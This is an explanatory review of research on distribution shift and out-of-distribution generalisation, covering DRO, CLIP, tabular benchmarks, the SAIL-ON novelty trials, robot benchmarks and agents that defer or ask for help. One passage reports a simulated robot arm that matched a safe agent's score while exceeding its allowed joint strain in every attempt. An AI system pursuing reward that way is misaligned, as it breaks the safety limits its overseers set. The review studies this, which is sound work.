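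In group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), engineers divide the training data into groups and minimise the error of whichever group has the highest. This protects against any new mix of the same groups, because the average error over a mix can't exceed the error of the worst group. It gives no such guarantee for a group absent from the training data. In *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Jeong, Kahng and Kim add that a single classifier for all groups can be too restrictive when the groups differ a lot.

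In data augmentation, engineers add altered copies of the training examples, such as blurred or rotated images, and keep the original labels. They assume that the alterations resemble the coming shift and don't change the right answer. A rotated picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, but rotating a 6 can turn it into a 9.

In broad pretraining, a model first learns from a very large and varied collection of data, often from the internet, and engineers then adapt it to their task. This works if the collection contains something useful in the new domain.

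### Early results with images

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many of these methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules, so it was hard to tell whether a gain came from a new method or from better tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets, and gave every method the same opportunity for tuning.

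Carefully tuned ordinary training classified 66.6% of held-out images correctly on average. IRM scored 65.4% and group DRO 64.8%. The best method, which matches simple statistics of the features across domains, scored 67.5%. The differences may be small because a handful of training domains isn't enough to distinguish features that are stable across domains from those that are stable only in the training domains.

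Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found that a model's accuracy on familiar images was a good guide to its accuracy on new ones. They built a second test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs but kept nearly the same ranking. On a graph of new accuracy against old, the models lay close to a straight line.

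A method can therefore improve accuracy on new data simply by making a model better at everything. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated this from a specific gain in robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{new}} - \beta(A_{\text{old}})$$

Here A is a model's accuracy, and β(A_old) is the accuracy on new data that the line predicts from the model's accuracy on old data. Of the 204 models tested, few were much above the line. Training against artificial changes such as blur often did little for natural shifts, but training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases.

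In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that had learned to match 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. CLIP can sort images into classes without training for that task, by choosing the class name that fits best. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with a standard network, ResNet-101, that had learned from ImageNet. Both had the same accuracy on ImageNet itself:

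| Test images | Standard network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The second ImageNet test set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs that fooled an earlier network | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because researchers chose its photographs from those that a network similar to ResNet-101 got wrong. But CLIP was far above the line on the other sets too. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly.

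### Which methods help with which shifts?

Much important data, including hospital records and credit histories, comes in tables rather than images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a similar pattern across 15 tabular tasks and 19 types of model, with a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on old and new data.

The pattern depends on the type of shift, however. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 methods on census, taxi and road accident data, with about 200 settings for each method. They split each drop in accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. To do this, they picked out a distribution S of inputs that are common in both places. If e_old(x) and e_new(x) are a model's error rates on input x in the two places, the rise in error splits into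 three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[e_{\text{old}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{old inputs to shared inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[e_{\text{new}}] - \mathbb{E}_S[e_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{same inputs, new labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e_{\text{new}}] - \mathbb{E}_S[e_{\text{new}}]}_{\text{shared inputs to new inputs}}$$

The middle part measures concept shift, because the inputs stay the same and only their relation to the label changes. These are some of the results, where R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line can predict from old accuracy:

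| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

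Models' accuracy on the original data predicted their accuracy on new data well when the change was mainly in the inputs, and much less well when it was mainly in how inputs relate to outcomes (concept shift). Liu and colleagues created the first shift in the table by changing the mix of ages, but natural shifts were usually concept shifts. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, concept shift caused more than half of the drop.

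No method was consistently best across the shifts. Tree ensembles, which combine many simple decision trees, were competitive but still lost a lot of accuracy. DRO was very sensitive to its settings. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, an expanded version of the study that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, covers 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Again, the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

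In one case study, better data helped more than a better algorithm. Adding a column for how well each person speaks English cut the performance drop from 10.3 points to 2.1 when moving from California to Puerto Rico. The relation between the inputs and the outcome had seemed to change partly because the table lacked this information. But the study's technique for locating such problems compares labelled data from both places, so nobody could use it before an unforeseen shift.

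Missing columns may also explain a disappointing result for causal methods. According to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), models that used supposedly stable causes of an outcome did not generalise better on tabular data. This result is consistent with the theory, which guarantees stability only when a model has all the direct causes, because real tables rarely contain them all.

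DRO does better when the shift matches its design. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined the predictions of eight language models and compared ways of choosing how much weight each model gets. In two tests they created an extreme label shift, in which every test item belonged to the class that the models found hardest. They also used two natural shifts:

| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Robust satisficing |
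|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, hardest class only | 28.3% | 28.0% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| Types of question, hardest class only | 67.1% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.8% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| News topics, later years | 78.1% | 78.4% | 76.3% | 78.8% |

Group DRO gained about 3 to 4 points over ordinary training in the extreme label shifts and 1 point for the worst group, but lost 2 points on later news. The satisficing method did best in all four tests, though its advantage over ordinary training was 8 points on film reviews and less than 1 on news. It prepares a model for changes in how often each known label occurs, which is what the experimenters changed in the first two tests. Allowing a higher loss under normal conditions made the ensemble more accurate on the hardest reviews but less accurate on the usual mix.

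Whether DRO helps can depend on the direction of the shift. Li and colleagues simulated a shop with two products, one of which was more expensive to run out of. DRO ordered more of that product, which helped when demand for it rose but could do harm when demand rose mainly for the other one.

Slow changes test worst-case methods in a different way. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that use health records to predict which patients will attempt suicide within a year. The records came from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and spanned a change in diagnostic codes and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

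They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who went on to attempt suicide than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much a model's advantage over guessing shrinks with age:

$$\text{ageing} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{new model}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{old model}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{new model}} - 0.5}$$

For example, if a new model has an AUC of 0.80 and an older one scores 0.77 on the same patients, the older one has lost 10% of the advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.50). A pure worst-case method, which guards against every mixture of the models from past years, lost 5.2% after eight years. An ordinary model that pooled all past data lost 12.1%, and one trained on a single year lost more than 17%.

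The worst-case method nonetheless performed worst overall. On patients from 2020, versions trained in earlier years had an average AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.846 for the pooled model. Its performance, like the crude traffic predictor's, dropped little because it was weaker to begin with.

Xiong and colleagues got better results by guarding against fewer possibilities. Their own method, ADAPT, also considers mixtures of past and present models, but it discards those that predict badly for current patients and guards against the worst of the rest. Its performance fell 7.7% after eight years, and its average AUC on the 2020 patients was 0.881. It also beat the others on 2020 patients at a different hospital system, Duke, with 0.800 against 0.771 for the pooled model and 0.730 for the pure worst-case method.

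ADAPT assumes that the future will roughly recombine patterns from the past and present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would also require other strategies. The 2020 results are encouraging because that year included a pandemic. But the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it could stay the same even if every patient's risk doubled.

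### Was the unseen domain really unseen?

All these experiments depend on the held-out data being new to the model, and broad pretraining makes that doubtful. In the news test, Cetinkaya and colleagues chose the weights using headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested the ensemble on headlines from 2016 to 2018. But the eight language models came out years later, so their pretraining data may have included the test headlines.

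CLIP's success with paintings, cartoons and sketches may come from having seen many of them in its training data, which was gathered from the internet, rather than from an ability to handle unfamiliar images. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) retrained CLIP on natural images alone. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that its accuracy in other domains then fell to about the level of models trained only on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having seen such domains before.

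Since retraining a large model is expensive, Son and colleagues instead tried to remove some of what CLIP had learned, a technique called unlearning. They used DomainNet, a collection that includes clip art, paintings, sketches and photographs. They trained CLIP's image network until a second network could no longer distinguish its internal responses to DomainNet images from its responses to random noise. At the same time, they trained it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its general abilities. A control model received only the training on captioned images.

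Compared with the control, accuracy on DomainNet's clip art fell from 67% to 53%, and on its sketches from 57% to 46%. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets fell from 49.7% to 45.5%.

The unlearning only roughly reproduced the effect of never having seen a domain. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 81% to 73%, although photographs are not an unseen domain for CLIP. Accuracy on a separate collection of sketches fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%. The model had evidently lost something specific to DomainNet rather than its general knowledge of sketches.

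Son and colleagues then trained the unlearned model on ImageNet with several methods. One of these, MIRO, tries to preserve what a model learned in pretraining. It scored 74% on ImageNet, compared with 70% for regular training, but only 33% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions, where regular training scored 53%. Relying on pretraining is evidently risky when it didn't cover the new domain well, though the damage from unlearning may also have contributed to this result.

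Domain-adversarial training, which forces the whole network to ignore differences between domains, did not help either. It averaged 42.5% over the 33 datasets, compared with 43.6% for regular training and 45.5% for the unlearned model with no further training. Son and colleagues suggest that removing all information about domains also removes useful knowledge.

Their own method, CLIP-DCA, keeps this information but separates it from the classification. A language model proposed 512 visual styles, such as pixel art, and an image generator produced eight pictures in each. One part of CLIP learned to recognise the styles, while the part that classifies objects learned to ignore them. The method averaged 48.6% over the 33 datasets and scored 60% on the renditions. This is a promising use of data augmentation, but some of the artificial styles may have resembled the paintings and cartoons in the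 test.

### Testing on the future

Another way to keep test data out of pretraining is to use data recorded after the pretrained models were released. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this by comparing 13 forecasting methods on observations from 2026. Six were models pretrained on large collections of past time series. The rest were classical statistical methods and models trained separately on each dataset.

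Pretrained models performed best in five of seven groups of series. On Danish electricity data, a classical method called Theta ranked first, but its lead over the top pretrained models was not significant. On exchange rates, no method clearly beat any other.

The largest gains were for visits to Wikipedia pages. On weekly visits, the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. On weather and air quality, the gain was about 12.5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither regular seasonal patterns nor low noise explained these differences. Training data was a better explanation, because one family of models, TimesFM, had learned largely from Wikipedia visits up to late 2023.

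Wikipedia visits might suit pretrained models in general, so the researchers compared TimesFM with another pretrained family, Chronos, on the same series. They ranked the six pretrained models on each series. TimesFM ranked better than Chronos by an average of 0.53 places on Wikipedia visits, but by only 0.09 places on other series.

No model could have memorised the 2026 data, but TimesFM had already learned how such series tend to behave. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the link an association, not a proven mechanism. The effect was modest, and the evidence comes from a single domain and relies on one company's description of its training data. Still, the study shows that a domain is not new to a model just because the test data was collected after training. A better test would withhold whole domains from training, which requires developers to disclose what they trained on.

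### Is broad coverage a form of preparation?

One could reply that designers should want familiarity. A hospital needs its software to handle an unusual scan correctly, whether through some general ability or because the software was trained on thousands of similar scans. The theorems of Wolpert and of Ben-David and colleagues also imply that success in a new domain has to come from something the domain shares with past data. On this view, pretraining on more of the world is a good way to prepare for the unknown, because it leaves fewer situations unfamiliar.

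I think this reply is right about what makes a system useful. A large collection of text and images can fill many gaps like the absence of locusts from the farmer's records, and nobody has to predict which part will be needed. CLIP also kept most of its average accuracy after unlearning, so not all of its abilities depended on the domains in DomainNet.

If a model does well on sketches because it has seen many sketches, its score is little evidence of how it would do on a kind of image missing from the internet. A crisis is more likely than an ordinary day to involve things nobody has recorded. For a disease that doesn't exist yet, a model can only use knowledge of other diseases, and it may not be obvious which of them is a good guide.

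A system can also lose coverage as it specialises. Son and colleagues found that on the datasets least like ImageNet, every method that retrained the whole of CLIP on ImageNet did worse than the original model. Methods that changed only a small part of CLIP did best on those datasets, but they gained just 1 or 2 points. Simulated circuits similarly lost their readiness for new goals once their goal stopped changing. Engineers who specialise a broad model for one task may therefore lose some of the protection they chose it for.

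The pretrained models were also overconfident. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had each method produce a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Averaged over the seven groups, every pretrained model's ranges contained it less often than that, and the worst model's did so only 71% of the time. The classical methods' ranges were conservative, containing the true value more than 80% of the time. A planner who picked the most accurate forecaster and used its ranges to decide how large a reserve to keep could end up with too small a reserve.

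### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Some distribution shifts are deliberate. An attacker can alter an input, sometimes so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, to make a model give the wrong answer. Engineers respond with adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data. This prepares the model for a known family of attacks but gives only limited protection against others.

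In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image models against particular types of alteration and tested them on 32 attacks of five types. Protection against one type did not always carry over to another, and sometimes made a model more vulnerable to it. Whether it carried over also depended on the strength of the attacks, so testing at a single strength could be misleading.

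Training against every known type of perturbation at once is an obvious remedy, but gaining robustness to some types can reduce robustness to others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this tradeoff is unavoidable in a simple statistical problem. In their experiments, models trained against several types were less robust to each than models trained against that type alone.

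A more general approach is to disturb a model's internal activity, rather than its inputs, during training. Engineers then don't need an example of each attack, because many different inputs can produce a similar disturbance inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested this on models that classify images, classify text and generate text in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually protected better against new attacks and gave better results on unaltered data.

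This resembles a hospital's backup generator, but unlike a storm, an attacker can study a defence and look for whatever it fails to cover.

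## Blind tests with changes hidden from the designers

Attackers find gaps that designers overlooked and can't easily find themselves. Suppose an engineer builds a delivery robot and tests it on ten surprises, such as a blocked pavement and a broken wheel. The engineer probably also thought of these surprises while building the robot, and if it fails, the engineer fixes it and repeats the test until it passes. The robot is neither designed for nor tested on problems that never occurred to the engineer.

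*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams designed agents, and six other teams invented changes to test them with. The programme kept the changes secret from the designers. Each agent also had to work in several domains, so its designers could not tailor it to one. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, a Minecraft-like game and the recognition of people's activities from sensors in their homes.

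The programme divided changes into eight types, illustrated here with chess:

| What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of your own |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
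| Goals | To win, you must capture one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle all eight types in three domains, and also in a separate military one.

### How a trial works

Before a trial, the agent under test and a baseline agent both learn the ordinary version of the task. The baseline is a good conventional system that cannot adapt. Both agents then play a series of games. At some point the evaluators introduce a change without announcing it and keep it in place for the rest of the trial. They record how well both agents perform, and whether and when the agent under test reports a change. They repeat this many times, varying when the change occurs.

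Two ratios summarise how well the agent copes:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}}} \qquad\qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}} + P_{\text{baseline, after}}}$$

P is performance, such as the share of games won. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent's performance after the change with the baseline agent's performance before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change. The evaluators calculate both measures for the whole period after the change and for parts of it, to see whether the agent improves.

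The figures below are invented. In each case, the baseline won 80% of its chess games before the change.

| Invented case | Agent wins after | Baseline wins after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent recovers | 60% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The change harms neither | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The change ruins both | 8% | 8% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A PTI of 0.5 can mean that both agents perform well or that both perform badly, and only the NRP distinguishes the two cases. But the NRP doesn't measure an agent against its own earlier performance, so an agent that was better than the baseline from the start can score above 1 without adapting.

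### Results in three domains

Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, report a blind test of OTACON, a system that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to identify which of 11 activities, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine, someone is doing at home. Each trial lasted 200 simulated days, and a change occurred between day 30 and day 50. OTACON's developers learned what the changes were only after the evaluation.

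OTACON uses a statistical model of ordinary sensor data to give each new record x a surprise score, −log p(x), which is higher for less likely records. If the scores shift persistently, OTACON reports a change and estimates when it began. If accuracy has also fallen, OTACON retrains on data collected after that point. Once it has reported a change, it receives the correct answers for up to half of its guesses.

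These are averages over 90 trials for each type of change:

| Change | Trials with correct detection | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: extra sensors start working | 17% | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Agents: the resident's habits jump one to ten months ahead | 94% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Actions: another resident's data replaces some or all of the old data | 90% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Relations: all the sensors in one room stop working | 17% | 1.05 | 0.51 |
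| Interactions: visitors arrive | 91% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Environment: cold sets off motion sensors at random | 57% | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| Goals: the resident pretends to go out | 87% | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| Events: the resident does everything faster | 22% | 1.06 | 0.52 |

OTACON rarely noticed when a room's sensors stopped working, but its accuracy hardly suffered. The baseline's accuracy hardly suffered either, since the PTI is close to 0.5. The remaining sensors probably provided enough information. The NRP is slightly above 1 partly because OTACON's developers had tuned it better than the baseline, so OTACON was usually slightly more accurate before anything changed.

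Adaptation mattered more when another resident's data appeared. OTACON's NRP was 0.79 over the first 20 days after the change but 1.18 over the whole period. A standard drift detection method would have been a poor trigger for retraining here, because even after tuning it raised a false alarm in at least 76% of trials for every type of change, compared with at most 11% for OTACON.

OTACON's developers had chosen how often it should retrain by practising on changes they invented themselves. Practising this way may therefore help prepare a system for changes other people devise, even though it would be a poor test of how well the system handles them.

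The Minecraft-like game gave less reassuring results. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, built an agent that had to gather materials and make a pogo stick. They compared a basic version, which reasons with explicit rules, with versions that had one or both of two additions:

| Version | Trials with correct detection | NRP | Pogo stick made |
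|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.3% | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| With a model of how other characters behave | 86.1% | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| With trial-and-error learning | 84.7% | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 68.1% | 61.9% |

The version that was best at detecting changes was the worst at recovering from them. Goel and colleagues think the two additions, which worked better separately, interfered with each other. Other characters may have reacted to the agent's experiments, and the behaviour model may then have flagged those reactions as a further change for the agent to investigate. However, they ran each version through the full set of trials only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

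Individual trials show that an agent can cope with a change without noticing it or explaining it. When a rival character started mining diamonds first, the basic agent didn't notice, but it did well because its own plan happened to put diamonds first too. In another trial, a new kind of birch tree gave no rubber. The version with trial-and-error learning cut down every birch, which left its planner only oaks to choose from. This solved the problem, though the agent had no explanation of what was wrong with the birches.

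The designers knew 216 of the 288 changes during development, and the averages in the table combine known and hidden ones. A test of the agent's vision system reported the two separately. The designers set the system's threshold so that 95% of its alarms were correct on changes they knew about. The threshold worked less well on an outside team's changes, where only 85% of alarms were correct. The system caught 85% of the games with the outside team's changes, compared with 67% for the known changes, so the outside team's changes were probably not harder to see.

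The third domain was Angry Birds, where players use a slingshot to fire birds at pigs. *Science Birds Novelty*, by Xue, Pinto and colleagues, describes a 2021 contest with six hidden changes. One turned the game upside down, and another added an egg-shaped object that deducted 10,000 points when hit. OpenMIND had the best detection score of the six agents but came fifth on points. The winner on points, CIMARRON, ranked fourth at detection. BamBirds detected changes correctly in 6% of trials but finished above OpenMIND on points. Points also depend on how well an agent plays the ordinary game, so they don't measure recovery alone.

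### What the programme found

Holder, Langley and colleagues report that, across the programme, recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents withstood a change without adapting because their methods didn't rely on what had changed. For example, if rooks and bishops swap places, a chess program that memorises openings will play worse, but one that works out every position from scratch may hardly be affected.

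Several teams also built agents that could characterise a change, for instance by identifying which of the eight types it was. This did not help the agents adapt much, because the type of change is too general to determine a response. If chess pieces start moving by themselves, for example, a player who knows only that "the environment" has changed still has to work out what to do.

Detecting a change can still matter if it brings help. OTACON received correct answers only after it reported a change, so if it had missed a harmful one, it would have had no correct answers to learn from. Agents that act have an advantage because they can try something and see what happens, while a system that only classifies images needs someone to supply the correct labels.

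Secrecy made it hard for outside reviewers to check results that depended on hidden changes. The programme also found no way to tell in advance how difficult a change would be. Difficulty depends on the agent as well as the change, so an average score over many changes partly reflects which ones the evaluators chose.

### Did the list of types give too much away?

Knowing the eight types of change doesn't help designers much, because most of the types are too broad. "Environment", for example, covers pieces that move by themselves, a board that shrinks and many other possibilities, and no single preparation deals with them all.

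Examples of changes reveal more about the hidden ones than the types do. The software for the Angry Birds contest came with 12 sample changes, including one that rotated the picture by 180 degrees and one that turned it grey. The hidden changes included an upside-down game and a picture with altered colours, which would have been fairly familiar to a team that had prepared for the samples.

The format of the trials also gave designers reason to expect a sudden, lasting change that would usually leave the task possible. But a real crisis can bring several changes at once or make the original task pointless.

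However, secrecy led OTACON's developers to prepare more broadly. They designed it to cope with new household activities, which the evaluators never introduced because they had no real data on any. Developers who had seen the list of changes would have had little reason to do this. SAIL-ON is therefore better evidence about surprises than a designer's own test, but it mostly concerns unknown changes from a loosely described family, and perhaps some new combinations, rather than shocks unrelated to anything seen before.

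### Benchmarks that publish their shifts

Several robot benchmarks from 2026 instead list every shift in advance. Anyone can then repeat the test and compare methods fairly, but designers can also train their systems for the listed shifts.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot models on simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. It makes 22 kinds of change before the robot starts and 20 while the robot is working. The latter include moving the target, blocking the camera's view and delaying the robot's actions. The models completed 64% to 98% of tasks under ordinary conditions. Changes during a task lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The most robust model, LingBot-VA, fell from 98.5% to 81.8%.

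Some failures suggest that the robots were repeating familiar movements. They reached for the usual position of the target after the target had moved, and they made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless. More frequent camera updates did not reliably help. Across five kinds of change made during a task, updating twice as often raised average success from 21.6% to 24.1%, but updating eight times as often lowered it to 19.2%.

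Combinations were much harder than single changes. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 69.6% of the time under one change and 94.2% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 66% of the time under both (0.696 × 0.942), but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The other four models in this experiment did about as badly. This is direct evidence that a system can handle two familiar changes separately and still fail when they occur together.

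Training on listed changes helped a great deal with some of them. The researchers trained a model called π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, using five families of change, and then tested it on other tasks with the same families. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With an obstacle in the robot's path, it rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with a shifted camera it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The robot had learned to deal with known kinds of change in new tasks, but the experiment did not test new kinds of change.

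### Training in many simulators

Engineers who can't predict the exact conditions a robot will meet often use **domain randomisation**. They train it in many simulators whose physical settings, such as friction, weight and motor strength, vary at random. Unlike worst-case design, this usually aims for the best average result:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\,[J(\pi;\theta)]$$

Here π is the robot's policy, θ is one combination of settings, and J is the average total reward the policy earns with those settings. The engineers choose p, the frequency of each combination in training.

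Suppose a robot has to push a box weighing 20 newtons. The force it needs is the weight times the coefficient of friction, so if that coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.8 in training, the robot needs between 6 and 16 newtons. A robot that always pushes with 17 newtons will move the box in every training simulator, and so will one that keeps pushing harder until the box moves. On a rougher floor with a coefficient of 0.9, the box needs 18 newtons, so the first robot fails, while the second succeeds because it has learned to adapt. Neither robot has learned how to handle a different kind of change, such as a box glued to the floor.

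*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this and other ways of training robust agents across 273 listed settings, covering changes in physics, sensors, actions, timing and appearance. In the main comparison, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest shifts, on a scale where fixed reference results are set to 0 and 100. Under the most severe shifts, both groups did worse and the advantage fell to 5.1 points.

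Among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, a version of domain randomisation did best when the physics changed or the robot's actions were delayed. Training an agent against an opponent that distorts its observations worked best for errors in sensors and actions. When several kinds of shift occurred together, the strongest agents Chen and colleagues tested fell below half their normal score.

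An agent can also score well while behaving dangerously. In a task where a simulated arm opened a drawer, an agent trained with domain randomisation performed as well as one trained to respect safety limits. But it exceeded the allowed strain on its joints in every attempt, while the other agent stayed within the limit in 84% of attempts.

Basic domain randomisation picks new settings for each training attempt and keeps them fixed until the attempt ends. A robot that trains this way gets no practice on a floor that becomes slippery halfway across. Engineers can add such changes to the training, but only the ones they think of.

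Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should say which part of the interaction changed, and when, instead of just calling a method "robust". A change might affect the starting position, what the agent observes, how it carries out its actions, how the world responds or what earns a reward. No method was best for every kind of change in the benchmarks and experiments they examined.

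### Stopping or asking for help

A system that can neither withstand a change nor adapt to it may still be able to stop or ask someone what to do. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the computer scientist Benjamin Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and one day finds a vase there. Its training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The robot cannot work out which is right from those data, however well it uses them, but a person could tell it in seconds.

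The robot first has to detect that its training doesn't cover the situation. Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it, the agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall, avoiding every obstacle on the way. They then let the agent hand control to an expert, and compared methods for deciding when to do so.

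Two simple rules worked best: asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and asking at random moments during play. An agent that misses the coin tends to stay in the level longer, so the second rule gives it more chances to ask. But the second rule works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. Several more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask, possibly because a coin in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect.

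Language models seem to have some useful sense of when to stop. In another experiment, 12 models each attempted 144 tasks that involved using software tools. Telling them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03. Simply telling them they were allowed to quit raised safety by 0.17.

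That is a large benefit for one added paragraph of instructions. However, another language model assigned the scores, and Plaut acknowledges that a general reminder about safety might have worked as well. In addition, the experiment measured caution about risky tasks, which may be familiar.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing after an unexpected change also raised the success rates of four robot models by 19 to 28 percentage points, but lowered a fifth model's by 16. Replaying actions from an undisturbed attempt lowered the average success rate of all five.

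Theory helps explain when asking is necessary. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of which brings a reward at every later step, while the other brings nothing forever. If the agent can learn only by pressing them, it may find out too late which is which. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can avoid such traps. If T is the number of steps, then as T grows,

$$\frac{\text{regret}(T)}{T} \to 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{requests for help}(T)}{T} \to 0$$

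Regret here is the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor. Over time, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

A second theorem covers agents that have no mentor but have a safe fallback that earns no reward. The agent acts in situations close to its training, cautiously tries slightly less familiar ones, and uses the fallback in the rest. Both theorems assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. The second also assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. This assumption fails for a deadly mushroom that looks almost like an edible one.

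Stopping is safe only if doing nothing is safe. That holds for a program that leaves an email unsent, but not for an aeroplane in mid-air. Relying on human help can also fail when a crisis affects many machines at once. Suppose 1,000 machines each need help once every 100 hours, and each request takes a person five minutes. One person can just about handle these ten requests an hour. If every machine needs help once an hour during a citywide emergency, the same service needs at least 84 people. Robotaxis that send confirmation requests to remote staff have the same weakness.

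### Can an agent look up what it doesn't know?

An agent can search for information or use a tool instead of waiting for help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that this lets agents handle shifts that no adjustment of a fixed model can. If a user asks about yesterday's news, neither the model's training data nor the question contains the answer, but a search might find it.

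They define the set of inputs that a model can handle, with an error of at most ε, after any practical adjustment of its parameters. An agent can also handle the inputs for which its outside resources are enough:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = R_{\text{model}} \cup R_{\text{resources}}$$

The agent's set can't be smaller than the model's, and it is larger whenever the resources supply something the model lacks. Wang and colleagues call this tautological. The comparison describes what an agent could do if it always chose the right response. A real agent may search for the wrong thing, or trust a bad source when the model alone would have been right.

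The advantage in this argument is still real, because an agent can get labels that are unavailable under the assumptions of Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility results. This won't help if nobody knows the answer yet, as in the first days of a new disease, unless the agent can run its own test.

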